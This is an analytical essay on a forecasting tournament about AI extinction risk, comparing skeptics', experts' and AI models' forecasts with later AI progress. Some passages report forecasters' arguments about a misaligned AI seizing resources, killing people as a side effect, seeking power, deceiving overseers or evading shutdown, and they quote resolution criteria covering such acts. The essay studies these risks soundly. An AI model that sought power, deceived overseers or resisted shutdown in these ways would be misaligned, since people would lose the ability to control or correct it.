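By a rough calculation, agreeing about growth alone would still leave the two sides about 20 points apart on risk. The skeptics' median risk estimates were 0.5% if the growth happens and 0.10% if it doesn't, so accepting the concerned group's 43% probability of growth would bring them to about 0.3%. The concerned group's medians were 26% and 19.75%, so accepting the skeptics' 2% probability would leave them at about 20%.

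The answer would still matter a great deal to the concerned group, for whom the question scored 8.9% of the maximum, more than any question due by 2030. But learning the answer would widen the median pair's disagreement by 5%. It seems right, as Rosenberg and colleagues suggest, that people who argue about the likelihood of explosive growth should spend more time on what it would imply for risk.

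A single year of 15% growth may also be too low a bar, because it doesn't distinguish between sustained growth of 15% a year and 30% a year. Pascal and Flint had agreed that it matters whether an AI could kill everyone with under 0.1% of its resources, and Pascal estimated how growth would affect this. If AI raised output by 15% a year for 30 years, the economy would be about 66 times its original size, and Pascal thought extinction with so small a share of resources was unlikely without radical new technology. At 30% a year, the economy would be about 2,600 times as large, and he thought it was fairly likely.

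### Would AI have a reason to kill everyone?

Speed and power are dangerous only if an AI's goals lead it to use them in ways that kill people. Most skeptics thought this was possible but saw no reason to think it likely. They argued that human extinction would help with few of the goals an AI might have. Gus imagined a machine happily spending its time on pure mathematics. Blake pointed out that people kill the cockroaches in their homes but don't try to kill every cockroach on Earth.

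The concerned group agreed that an AI might be indifferent to humans, but thought it would not need to hate people to be dangerous. Xander, repeating a well-known line, said that people are made of atoms an AI could use for something else. Riley expected a misaligned system to take over energy and materials, remove anyone who resisted, and kill others as a side effect of huge construction projects.

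Kim thought the argument undermined itself, because a very powerful AI has little need to exterminate people, while a weaker one has more need but is more likely to fail. This is a good objection to scenarios in which an AI kills out of fear. It is weaker against Riley's scenario, where the deaths are a by-product and become more likely as the AI becomes more powerful.

Eve and Wesley had the most technical exchange, about the thought experiment of an AI that is told to make as many paper clips as possible and destroys the world to do so. Eve cited an argument by Andrei Plakhov, an AI specialist at the technology company Yandex, that no engineer would set such a goal. A realistic goal would be to make a lot of paper clips in a limited time with limited resources, and the reward would level off, so that a quadrillion clips in a year might score worse than a billion in six months. Such an AI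 might evade taxes or steal, but it would gain nothing by taking over the planet.

Wesley, a concerned participant, replied that most worried researchers don't rely on the paper clip story. He said they expect an AI to understand what people meant and not care. He also cited a mathematical result that many kinds of agents tend to seek power, including some with limited goals. Eve answered that the result didn't show such behavior leading to extinction. By the end, the two had found a narrower question, whether theft and evasion by a very powerful system differ from taking control away from humans in kind or only in degree.

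Stella also worried that even if most systems had limited goals, somebody would eventually build one with unlimited goals, and the limited systems might be too constrained to stop it. She also thought a system trained on human behavior might copy it without acquiring human motives, then behave differently in new situations. Dean, by contrast, expected AI trained on human data to pick up human values. He also thought deception would take a system so much effort that it would perform worse and be caught. Researchers can at least test his claim about deception on existing models.

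Doubts about AI's goals explain only part of the skeptics' low forecasts. Gus, one of the skeptics, put the chance that a sentient AI would seek extinction at 15%, and suspected some other skeptics would find that high. But Gus's overall forecast was 0.5%, so the other steps must reduce the risk another thirtyfold.

Some of that reduction comes from the difficulty of killing everyone. Ike estimated that more than seven million people in Papua New Guinea live by subsistence farming, and thought many of them could survive if society collapsed elsewhere. Pascal replied that an AI might first change the world so that few people lived out of its reach.

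The rest of the disagreement comes from how the two sides expect people to respond. James compared humanity to an immune system that reacts to each attack, while Riley noted that regulation usually arrives years after the first problems. James also admitted that his low forecast depended partly on safety researchers' high ones, because their alarm made precautions more likely. If everyone came to share his forecast, there would be less reason to expect those precautions.

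### How much of the gap could be timing?

Disagreement about timing alone could produce a gap as large as the one FRI found. Two people could agree that AI will one day become the dominant power and that there is a 25% chance it then promptly wipes out humanity. If one expects AI to become dominant around 2045 and the other around 2450, the first will put the risk of extinction by 2100 near 25% and the second near zero.

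That would support the parameter reading, and the survey is partly consistent with it. But a test would require asking participants to estimate the risk assuming AI displaces humans by a given year, and FRI never did so. The closest evidence is from the 2022 follow-up, which asked participants to assume artificial general intelligence by 2070. The experts' median risk estimate was still six times the superforecasters'. That question had its own problems, and the skeptics see human-level AI as far short of AI dominance.

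The dispute over goals suggests that timing is only part of the answer. Some participants didn't think displacement would necessarily be bad. FRI describes one anonymous skeptic who thought that a vastly superintelligent AI would of course take power, and who trusted it to have absorbed human values by then. If that person expected such an AI in 2045 instead of 2450, their forecast might rise, but perhaps not by much. Disagreements about goals and human resilience are also factual, so they fit the parameter reading, but the facts concern systems that don't exist yet.

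The dates won't be settled by 2030. If people are still clearly in charge in 2060, the concerned group's median will have been wrong, while the skeptics' median could stand for another four centuries. Early signs may do little to move the skeptics. Flint had listed AI with a major physical presence in people's lives as a precondition for extinction, and gave a 75% chance that a robot would be able to assemble a detailed model car from written instructions by 2030. But Flint put the chance of catastrophe at 1.1% whether or not a robot could do this by then.

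## Did accurate short-term forecasters share a view of long-run risk?

Judging by the questions that have resolved, accurate short-term forecasters did not share a view of long-run risk. When FRI scored the 2022 tournament in 2025, people with good short-run records were about as likely to worry about long-run risk from AI as people with poor ones.

The answer matters most to people outside the dispute. They can already check a forecaster's predictions for 2024, long before anyone can check the same person's predictions for 2100. If the best forecasters for 2024 had given mostly high or mostly low estimates of AI risk, an outsider could have given that view more weight without having to judge arguments about AI's goals. Suppose a reader trusts the AI experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% equally, and so estimates the chance of extinction from AI at their average, about 1.7%. If the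 track records favored the experts three to one, the reader's estimate would rise to about 2.3%. If they favored the superforecasters three to one, it would fall to about 1%.

### How the tournament's forecasters scored

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, covering bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The 172 presumably counts each date separately when a question had several. The Forecasting Research Institute reports accuracy in standard deviations, which measure how far a score is from the middle relative to the usual spread of scores.

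Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field did almost equally well. The most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. If scores follow a bell curve, that is the difference between the 50th and 57th percentiles. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile.

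Two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend, did at least as well as the individual forecasters. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, which suited these formulas. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. It probably beat the no-change formula, though the evidence is weak, but it didn't beat the trend formula.

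The 38 questions were not a very good test of skill, because when a formula does as well as trained forecasters, differences in the forecasters' scores are partly due to luck.

### The experts expected more change, in AI and in climate

Both groups underestimated AI, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the results AI achieved on three standard tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students.

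| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal level at the Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

The averages are 24.6% for the experts and 9.7% for the superforecasters. The experts' median date for an Olympiad gold was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2035, but AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

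The four results aren't independent, because all of them depended on how fast language models improved after 2022, and anyone who got that wrong was likely to get all four wrong. Treated as a single observation, they favor the experts' picture of AI by about three to one, rather than the roughly 65 to 1 that multiplying the ratios would give if the results were independent. Three to one is also the ratio in the invented record that moved the reader from 1.7% to 2.3%, and even that small change assumes that people who forecast test scores well also forecast extinction well.

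On climate technology, the experts' forecasts were less accurate than the superforecasters'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

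In these results, specialists expected more change in their own field than generalists did. That expectation looks wise for AI, which moved quickly, but not for climate technology, which moved slowly. The AI and climate specialists were mostly different people, but the pattern is a reason for caution. The AI experts may have understood something about AI, or they may have shared an enthusiasm for their own subject in a field that happened to move quickly.

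### Accuracy and fear of AI

FRI sorted participants into four equal groups by accuracy and compared their median risk estimates for 2100. The correlations between short-run accuracy and each long-run risk estimate were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. FRI concludes that short-run accuracy has so far provided little evidence about whose long-run estimates deserve more trust.

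A null result is informative only if the study could have detected a link. With all 169 participants, the study would have had an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant correlation if the true one were about 0.21. But about half of the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out. For the same chance of detection, the true correlation would have to be about 0.26 with 110 people, and about 0.5 with the 29 AI experts who answered the extinction question.

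Luck in the scores weakens the test further. If half of the variation in accuracy scores came from luck, a real correlation of 0.3 between skill and risk estimates would appear as about 0.21. A test with 110 people would fail to detect it about 40% of the time. So the result is decent evidence against a strong link, but a modest one is still quite possible. A modest link wouldn't help an outsider much, because a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only 4% of the variation in people's risk estimates.

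The result also weakens the support skeptics can draw from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 announcement, which reported that the people best at predicting others' answers gave lower risk estimates. If that skill were a good proxy for accuracy about real events, the people most accurate about real events should have given lower estimates too. No such pattern appeared, though the test was too weak to rule one out.

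Everyone in the tournament was a fairly good forecaster, which makes any link between accuracy and views of long-run risk harder to see. But evidence from outside the tournament points the same way. Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, gave much higher estimates of AI risk than the tournament's superforecasters. A commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* guessed that Samotsvety's members had spent longer on the question and knew more about the technology. The commenter also warned that the two groups had answered differently worded questions, which makes the size of the gap hard to judge. Anyone who wants to rely on the best forecasters still has to choose which group to follow.

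More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. A yes would favor the experts' forecast nine to one, while a no would favor the superforecasters' by only about 1.1 to one, because both groups thought a no was likely. FRI also plans to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold distinctive views on existential risk.

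### Later scorecards

At the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a newsletter and website, asked its readers to forecast the year ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores the 421 people who answered. About three-quarters of them saw a greater than 10% chance that human-level machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction, so the group is a rough stand-in for the concerned side.

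| Measure | Value when asked | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 is the human level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% (24% with OpenAI's o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
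| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

These forecasters were close on most of the tests, but they underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern. They forecast only one year ahead, while the tournament's participants forecast two or three years ahead, so the two records are not directly comparable.

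The survey also produced a null result similar to FRI's. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast faster progress on the tests than people who expected them later. The first group's forecasts were slightly less accurate, though the difference wasn't significant. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect high test scores soon and still think human-level AI is far off if they don't think the tests measure much.

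FRI has since set up a panel that surveys computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters and the public every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts by the panel and others with what happened. Todd is a panelist, and in March 2025 he had argued that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030. In his assessment, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

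Some of the misses are very large. In August 2025 Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panelists' forecasts. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025, matching Epoch AI's figure, and 94% by September 2026. The panel's superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July.

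Mathematics was the biggest surprise. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an open problem of the stature of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In 2025, the FRI panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems by 2040. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. He had given a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027.

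Todd's summary matches the primary sources fairly well, with two corrections. He writes that most forecasters expected AI to manage three-hour software tasks by the end of 2026, as measured by METR at an 80% success rate, and that AI did so in April. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, which was above the public's forecast and just short of the other two, with more than seven months left in the year.

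The same survey also complicates his ranking. Superforecasters expected AI to handle eight-hour tasks by 2028, while the experts' median was 2030. Superforecasters may have expected slower progress than experts on every question in 2022, but they no longer do.

Todd also says that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI companies automate their own research and reach superintelligence within a few years. Two people behind the scenario, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. An update in July 2026 raised this to about 75%, near the bottom of Todd's range. This forecast from the worried side was therefore too fast on most measures. Revenue was again the exception. The scenario had the largest AI company reaching annualized revenue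 of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

Optimists who make public predictions have a poorer record. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts one success among the five prominent predictions it had settled by September. The failures include a prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are a poor sample, but they suggest that Todd's favorable assessment of company leaders depends on which of their statements are scored.

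These later scorecards all cover the same period of fast AI progress, when whoever expects the most progress will usually be the most accurate, whether or not they understand why it is happening. FRI's panel could eventually provide a better test, because its members disagree widely even where the median forecast is low. In FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the top quarter of superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% by 2030 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. By Todd's account, AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. FRI intends to find out which panelists were most accurate on questions like this and what they believe about other subjects.

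### Should the underestimate count against low risk estimates?

One argument for saying yes is that if AI is arriving sooner than the skeptics thought, more of whatever danger it brings falls before 2100, so a risk forecast that relied on a later arrival is too low. Another is that forecasters who keep underestimating progress should expect to do so again. Nearly all the misses were in that direction, and the group with the lower risk estimates missed by more. An Open Philanthropy analysis of an earlier Metaculus tournament with prize money had also found that forecasters underestimated progress on AI tests.

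Superforecasters seem to accept part of this. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, FRI asked its panel to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is the technology of a decade and 8 is the technology of a century. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, about twice the experts' increase.

But the AI experts were surprised too, and they had put the risk at 3%. If being surprised shows that a forecaster doesn't understand AI, it counts against the high estimates as well as the low ones. Within the tournament, the people who worried most had not forecast noticeably faster progress than the people who worried least. Their concern didn't come from a correct prediction about 2024, so the outcome does little to support it.

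Skeptics can also say that their doubts were about AI's real-world effects, which they expected to lag far behind its test scores, and some evidence supports them. Todd agrees with most forecasters that AI has not yet had large effects on economic output or employment. But AI companies' revenue grew much faster than even the worried readers of the AI Digest expected. Those readers also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from its models in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to "high" during 2025, and OpenAI did.

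The underestimate should probably count against a low risk estimate to the extent that the estimate depended on slow AI progress. That dependence seems limited for the typical superforecaster. When FRI asked the superforecasters after the 2022 tournament to assume artificial general intelligence by 2070, their median estimate rose only to 1%, a third of the AI experts' 3%. Some of them may also have been counting extinction from any cause, not just AI.

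## Have risk estimates moved as AI progress outran the forecasts?

Risk estimates have probably not moved much, though the evidence is poor. By December 2026, a mathematician working with AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, which appears to meet one of FRI's 2023 cruxes. AI had also come close to meeting another, out-forecasting a team of superforecasters. Neither side had expected such events to change its risk estimate much. FRI seems not to have asked the original participants its risk questions again, and its newer surveys asked different people.

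### Where five of the 2023 questions stand

The probabilities in the table are the 2023 medians from Rosenberg and colleagues.

| Event by 2030 | Skeptics' chance | Concerned group's chance | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | 20% | 10% | Apparently met, though a panel has the final say |
| AI forecasts better than a team of ten superforecasters | 19% | 33% | Close |
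| METR finds that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 25% | Open |
| Developers try to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | 5% | 30% | Unclear, because the wording is loose |
| At least 15% of Americans call AI the top national problem | 5% | 5% | Far off |

For the mathematics question to resolve yes, an AI system had to be "responsible for the solution to at least one of" the Collatz conjecture, the open problems among those David Hilbert set in 1900, and the open Millennium Prize problems. The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the pattern of the prime numbers, is both a Hilbert problem and a Millennium problem. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a Harvard mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof runs to more than 250,000 pages, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Anthropic Mathematician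 Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*. Alpöge also published millions of lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

The rules also require that "the key pieces of a solution were identified using prompts to an AI system", as judged by a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers. The panel would probably find that this condition is met here, since Alpöge says he discovered the proof while working with Claude. Credit is harder to assign for Navier–Stokes, another Millennium problem. OpenAI announced in September that one of its models had helped to solve it, and a dispute over credit followed.

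In 2023, neither side thought such a result would change its risk estimate much. The median skeptic's estimate was 0.12% if AI solved one of these problems and 0.10% if it didn't. The concerned group's median was 20% if AI solved one and 23.75% if it didn't, so the news would have left them slightly less worried. FRI collected no detailed reasons for the ten-minute questions, including this one, so it is hard to know why.

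The real effect may be larger. Participants forecast what they would think if AI solved any problem on the list at any time up to 2030. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis only three and a half years later is a stronger sign of fast progress than most of the events they probably had in mind.

### Has AI caught up with superforecasters?

The forecasting question required an AI system in 2030 to be "more accurate than the median forecast from a team of 10 superforecasters" on 100 questions. Half of these would be on topics with a long record, like the price of oil, and half on topics without one, like a close mayoral race in a small town.

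The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs a similar test, ForecastBench, which mixes questions about data series such as share prices with questions from prediction sites. In July 2026, FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best one, from the company Cassi AI, was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on the questions from prediction sites. Across all questions, if Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap as large as the one FRI measured would occur by chance about 41% of the time.

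That is parity, and the 2023 question requires AI to be better. The comparison is also shaky. FRI last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and it compares them with newer AI systems using a statistical extrapolation that it admits becomes less reliable over time. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human score dates from a single exercise two years earlier. The objection is sound, though Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions. FRI planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026.

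A high rank on the questions from prediction sites is also weak evidence of judgment, because FRI shows every forecaster the site's current price, which combines many people's opinions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that by August 11 none of the 527 forecasters FRI had tested had beaten that price, after allowing for the number of tests. A system that repeated the price would have done about as well as the best of them.

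Metaculus provides better evidence because it compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, which could easily be due to luck (p = 0.935). They had won by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Even so, four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. AI has probably caught up with strong human teams without clearly passing them, and a yes by 2030 now looks likely.

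In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster de Neufville (2026) now thinks the best language models are close to the best human forecasters on social and political questions. A year earlier, he had written that they couldn't compete. He works with a company that builds AI forecasters.

In 2023, the median skeptic put the risk of catastrophe at 0.20% if AI outperformed superforecasters at forecasting and 0.10% if it didn't. The concerned group's estimates were 26% and 21%. Nine of the 11 skeptics were superforecasters themselves.

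These two questions are also weak evidence about which side forecasts AI better. The skeptics thought the mathematical result twice as likely as the concerned group did, while the concerned group thought the forecasting result 1.7 times as likely as the skeptics did. If the two events are treated as independent, the skeptics' medians imply a 3.8% chance that both questions resolve yes, and the concerned group's imply 3.3%.

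### The questions still open

The METR question resolves yes only if evaluators conclude that leading models have all three abilities, including the ability to "successfully evade being deactivated", so a high score alone is not enough. If evaluators disagree, a panel decides what most of them believe.

METR's best-known measure is the length of software task that AI can complete. By May 2026, AI could complete tasks of about three hours with 80% reliability. That ability would help an AI copy itself onto new machines, but the measure doesn't test whether an AI could pay for those machines or keep people from switching it off. The crux that FRI expected to narrow the disagreement most, by about 5%, is therefore still open.

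The question about power-seeking has two parts. First, an AI system that cost at least $10 million to develop must do at least one of seven things on its own initiative. These range from dramatic acts, such as seizing weapons or infiltrating the controls of a power plant, to much less dramatic ones, such as opening a bank account, hacking, or trying to manipulate people into acting for it. Second, its developers must respond by trying to "disable or destroy an AI system of their own creation."

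An AI agent that broke into another company's computers without instructions would satisfy the first part. The second is harder to judge, because a developer that suspended the system for two weeks, fixed the fault and restarted it would arguably have disabled it, but the question's author probably had something more permanent in mind. The rules do not provide for a panel to decide, so readers could reach different answers from the same facts.

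The Forecasting Research Institute mentions two other restrictions from 2026: Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model, and a US directive in June that suspended foreign nationals' access to two of the company's models. These clearly don't count, because they limited who could use the models but left them running.

Of the five questions, this loosely worded one also makes the largest difference to the concerned group's risk estimates. Their median risk was 30% if it resolved yes and about 18% if it didn't, a gap of 12 points. The gap was no more than five points for any of the other four. The skeptics' medians for this question were 0.20% and 0.12%.

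The question on public concern can't resolve early because it refers to a Gallup poll published on January 1, 2030. It resolves yes if at least 15% of respondents name AI as the country's most important problem. At the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's scorecard, 0.625% named computers or technology, a broader category than AI alone, so the share would have to grow 24-fold. People can worry about AI and still think inflation or immigration is a bigger problem, so the question may resolve no even if concern about AI grows a lot.

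### What do the newer surveys put the risk at?

FRI asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) about catastrophe in the panel's ninth wave, from May 19 to June 10, 2026. As in the 2022 tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of about a tenth of humanity or more within five years, and AI had to be its direct cause. The median expert put the chance at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. FRI also asked for forecasts assuming slow or rapid AI progress up to 2030.

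The table compares these answers with the 2022 tournament and with AIRO, FRI's dashboard of forecasts made by AI models.

| Forecasters | AI catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, 2022 | – | – | 12% | 20% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | – | – | 2.13% | 9% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| The same, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% | – |
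| The same, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| AI models (AIRO), September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% | 19% |

Treating the figures for 2100 as a trend would imply that AI experts more than halved their risk estimates during four years in which AI progress kept outpacing their forecasts.

The fall is probably an illusion, because the change in who answered could easily account for all of it. The 12% came from about 30 AI specialists in a tournament that drew many of its experts from the effective altruism movement, whereas LEAP recruits prominent AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists. FRI's summary of the ninth wave gives catastrophe medians only for experts, so it has no figure to compare with the superforecasters' 2.13%.

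On the ninth wave's question about a smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, superforecasters gave a 70% chance by 2050. They gave a one-in-four chance that, if it happened at all, it would happen by 2031. Together these imply about a 17% chance by 2031. In 2023, the median skeptic gave only a 3% chance that AI would cause more than 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days by 2030. The two figures can't be compared, even though they come from similar people, because one bad accident could kill 50, whereas very few disasters kill 10,000 in three days.

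Definitions matter even more in *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 survey of 272 experts by researchers at MIT. It reports at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years for 18 of the 24 kinds of AI risk it covers, over 30 times the LEAP experts' 0.3% for roughly the same period. But the MIT survey counted more than a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses as catastrophic, while the LEAP threshold, a tenth of humanity, is more than 800 million people, so someone could consistently accept both estimates.

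#### How much would faster progress change the estimates?

LEAP's slow and rapid scenarios bear more directly on whether progress should have moved the estimates. The experts' median risk estimate for 2100 is five times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one.

Suppose a single forecaster held these views and thought one of the two scenarios had to come true. An overall estimate of 5% would imply a 37.5% chance of rapid progress (0.375 × 10% + 0.625 × 2% = 5%). Learning which scenario was right would have a VOI of about 8% of the maximum, compared with 1.35% for the METR question among the concerned group in 2023. So the pace of AI progress matters to these experts, taken as a whole. But complete certainty about rapid progress would only double the estimate to 10%, and the median concerned participant in 2023 already gave a 20% chance to an outcome much worse than the loss of a tenth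 of humanity.

The experts' written reasons may explain why the effect isn't larger. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because governments and the public have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would reach the 10% threshold, since some expected earlier accidents to lead to protective rules. Skeptics made the same argument in 2023.

### Risk forecasts made by AI models

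AIRO takes the median forecast of four leading AI models each week. At launch, these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, each model chooses its own web searches, reads the results, and submits probabilities with a short explanation.

On September 10, 2026, the models' forecasts were 12.3% for an AI catastrophe by 2100, more than twice the LEAP experts' figure, and 19% for a catastrophe from any cause. Both numbers are almost identical to the tournament experts' answers in 2022. The models can search the web, where the tournament's results are easy to find, so their forecasts may partly come from those results.

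The models are also an example of how accuracy on short-run questions doesn't bring agreement about the long run. AI systems now forecast about as well as superforecasters, but these models' estimate for 2100 is nearly six times what superforecasters gave in 2022. Some of that difference could come from the four years between the two estimates, and nobody can yet check either one.

Every week, AIRO also tests how AI progress affects the forecasts. Each model predicts the best score that any AI will achieve in six months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. It then forecasts the risk again, assuming faster or slower progress. In September, the median prediction was a score of 176 by March 10, 2027. When each model assumed a score that it thought had a one-in-four chance of being exceeded, its forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of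 1.42. This would raise the group's forecast from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

This effect is much weaker than in LEAP, where the experts' estimate for 2030 was about 12 times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. But six months of strong gains on a benchmark index is a modest surprise, while LEAP's scenarios range from an AI assistant to an AI that outperforms the best people at nearly everything.

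AIRO runs every week, so it could in time show whether risk estimates follow AI progress. A rise would be hard to interpret, though, because the group of models changes as companies release new ones. The Forecasting Research Institute picks the four highest-scoring models, keeping one from each family. It reports that their forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. If a new model that also forecast 7.5% replaced Opus 5, the median would rise to at least 6.75% even if the other three forecasts stayed the same.

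### The same people, asked twice

Researchers can only find out whether progress changes people's minds by asking the same people the same question more than once. One of the 2023 cruxes depends on FRI doing this in 2030, by surveying the tournament's superforecasters again to see whether their median estimate of AI risk has reached 5%.

Until then, the best substitute is a question about AI's importance by 2040 that LEAP asked in 2025 and again in 2026. On its ten-point scale, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the share of experts who considered 8 the most likely level grew from 38% to 53%.

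About 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, while 15% raised it and 11% lowered it by more than a point. The average forecast rose over the nine months, during which AI improved a great deal, but many participants must have seen this progress and concluded that their earlier forecasts were still roughly right.

Forecasts of AI's importance are also a poor measure of how dangerous people expect it to be, since electricity and agriculture were important and did far more good than harm. The superforecasters had raised their forecasts of AI's importance the most, and they were also the most hopeful about its effects. In the same survey, 70% of them expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be somewhat or very positive, compared with 57.5% of the experts and 42% of the public. FRI asked about good and bad effects only in the later survey,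 so we can't tell whether the superforecasters had become more or less hopeful since 2025.

The superforecasters' expected dates have moved closer to the experts' too. In 2022 their median date for an advanced AI system was 14 years later than the experts'. In the spring of 2026 they expected artificial general intelligence by 2047 and the experts by 2050, in each case assuming that it arrives this century, which both groups thought 80% likely. The definitions differ, since the 2026 question required AI to outperform strong professionals at most non-physical work for no more than five times the cost. But both groups answered the same question each time, so the gap has probably closed. If the superforecasters had given low risk estimates mainly because they expected later dates, their estimates should by now be close to the experts'. To find out whether they are, a new survey would have to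 ask both groups about the risk again, using the 2022 wording.

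## Do these results show a difference of worldview?

A difference of worldview would produce these results, but a disagreement about AI in the 2040s and beyond would produce almost the same ones. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the 2023 collaboration had found evidence against misunderstanding and short-term expectations as causes of the gap, and significant evidence for long-term expectations and worldview. He was less sure about worldview, which he said was much harder to study with data, and FRI had no "coherent narrative about worldviews" that he could state with confidence. The evidence comes mostly from participants' forum posts, calls and answers to a final survey, and Rosenberg and colleagues leave a detailed analysis of it to others.

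Karger uses "worldview" to mean beliefs that reach beyond AI, such as whether people coordinate well on hard problems or whether regulations have the effects people expect. His favorite example is whether the world came close to a nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War, which two people can disagree about even if they know the same history. If people who fear AI mostly think it did, and people who don't mostly think it didn't, the two groups disagree about how fragile the world is, and their disagreement about AI is only one example of that. Karger hoped to ask about this in later work.

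### Where each side starts

The skeptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid human extinction unlikely. The concerned group tended to start from what happens when a more intelligent species arrives, as when humans wiped out large mammals on most continents. On this view, humanity's prospects are poor once AI is much more capable than people.

Both groups accepted the rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Skeptics thought it was that AI will end a species that has lasted hundreds of thousands of years, while concerned participants thought it was that humans will go on living safely alongside something smarter than they are.

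The two sides count different kinds of past cases. Humanity has survived at least 2,000 centuries, so someone who counts centuries might start with a chance of extinction in the next century below 1 in 2,000, or 0.05%. That is close to the median skeptic's 0.10%. Someone who counts encounters between a species and a much more capable rival would start with a far higher chance. Both arguments rely on past frequencies, and neither set of cases includes an AI.

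Facts can also change these starting points. One concerned participant lowered their risk estimate by almost a quarter because they learned that *Homo sapiens* had been less deadly to other human species than expected, so their worldview is at least partly a belief about prehistory.

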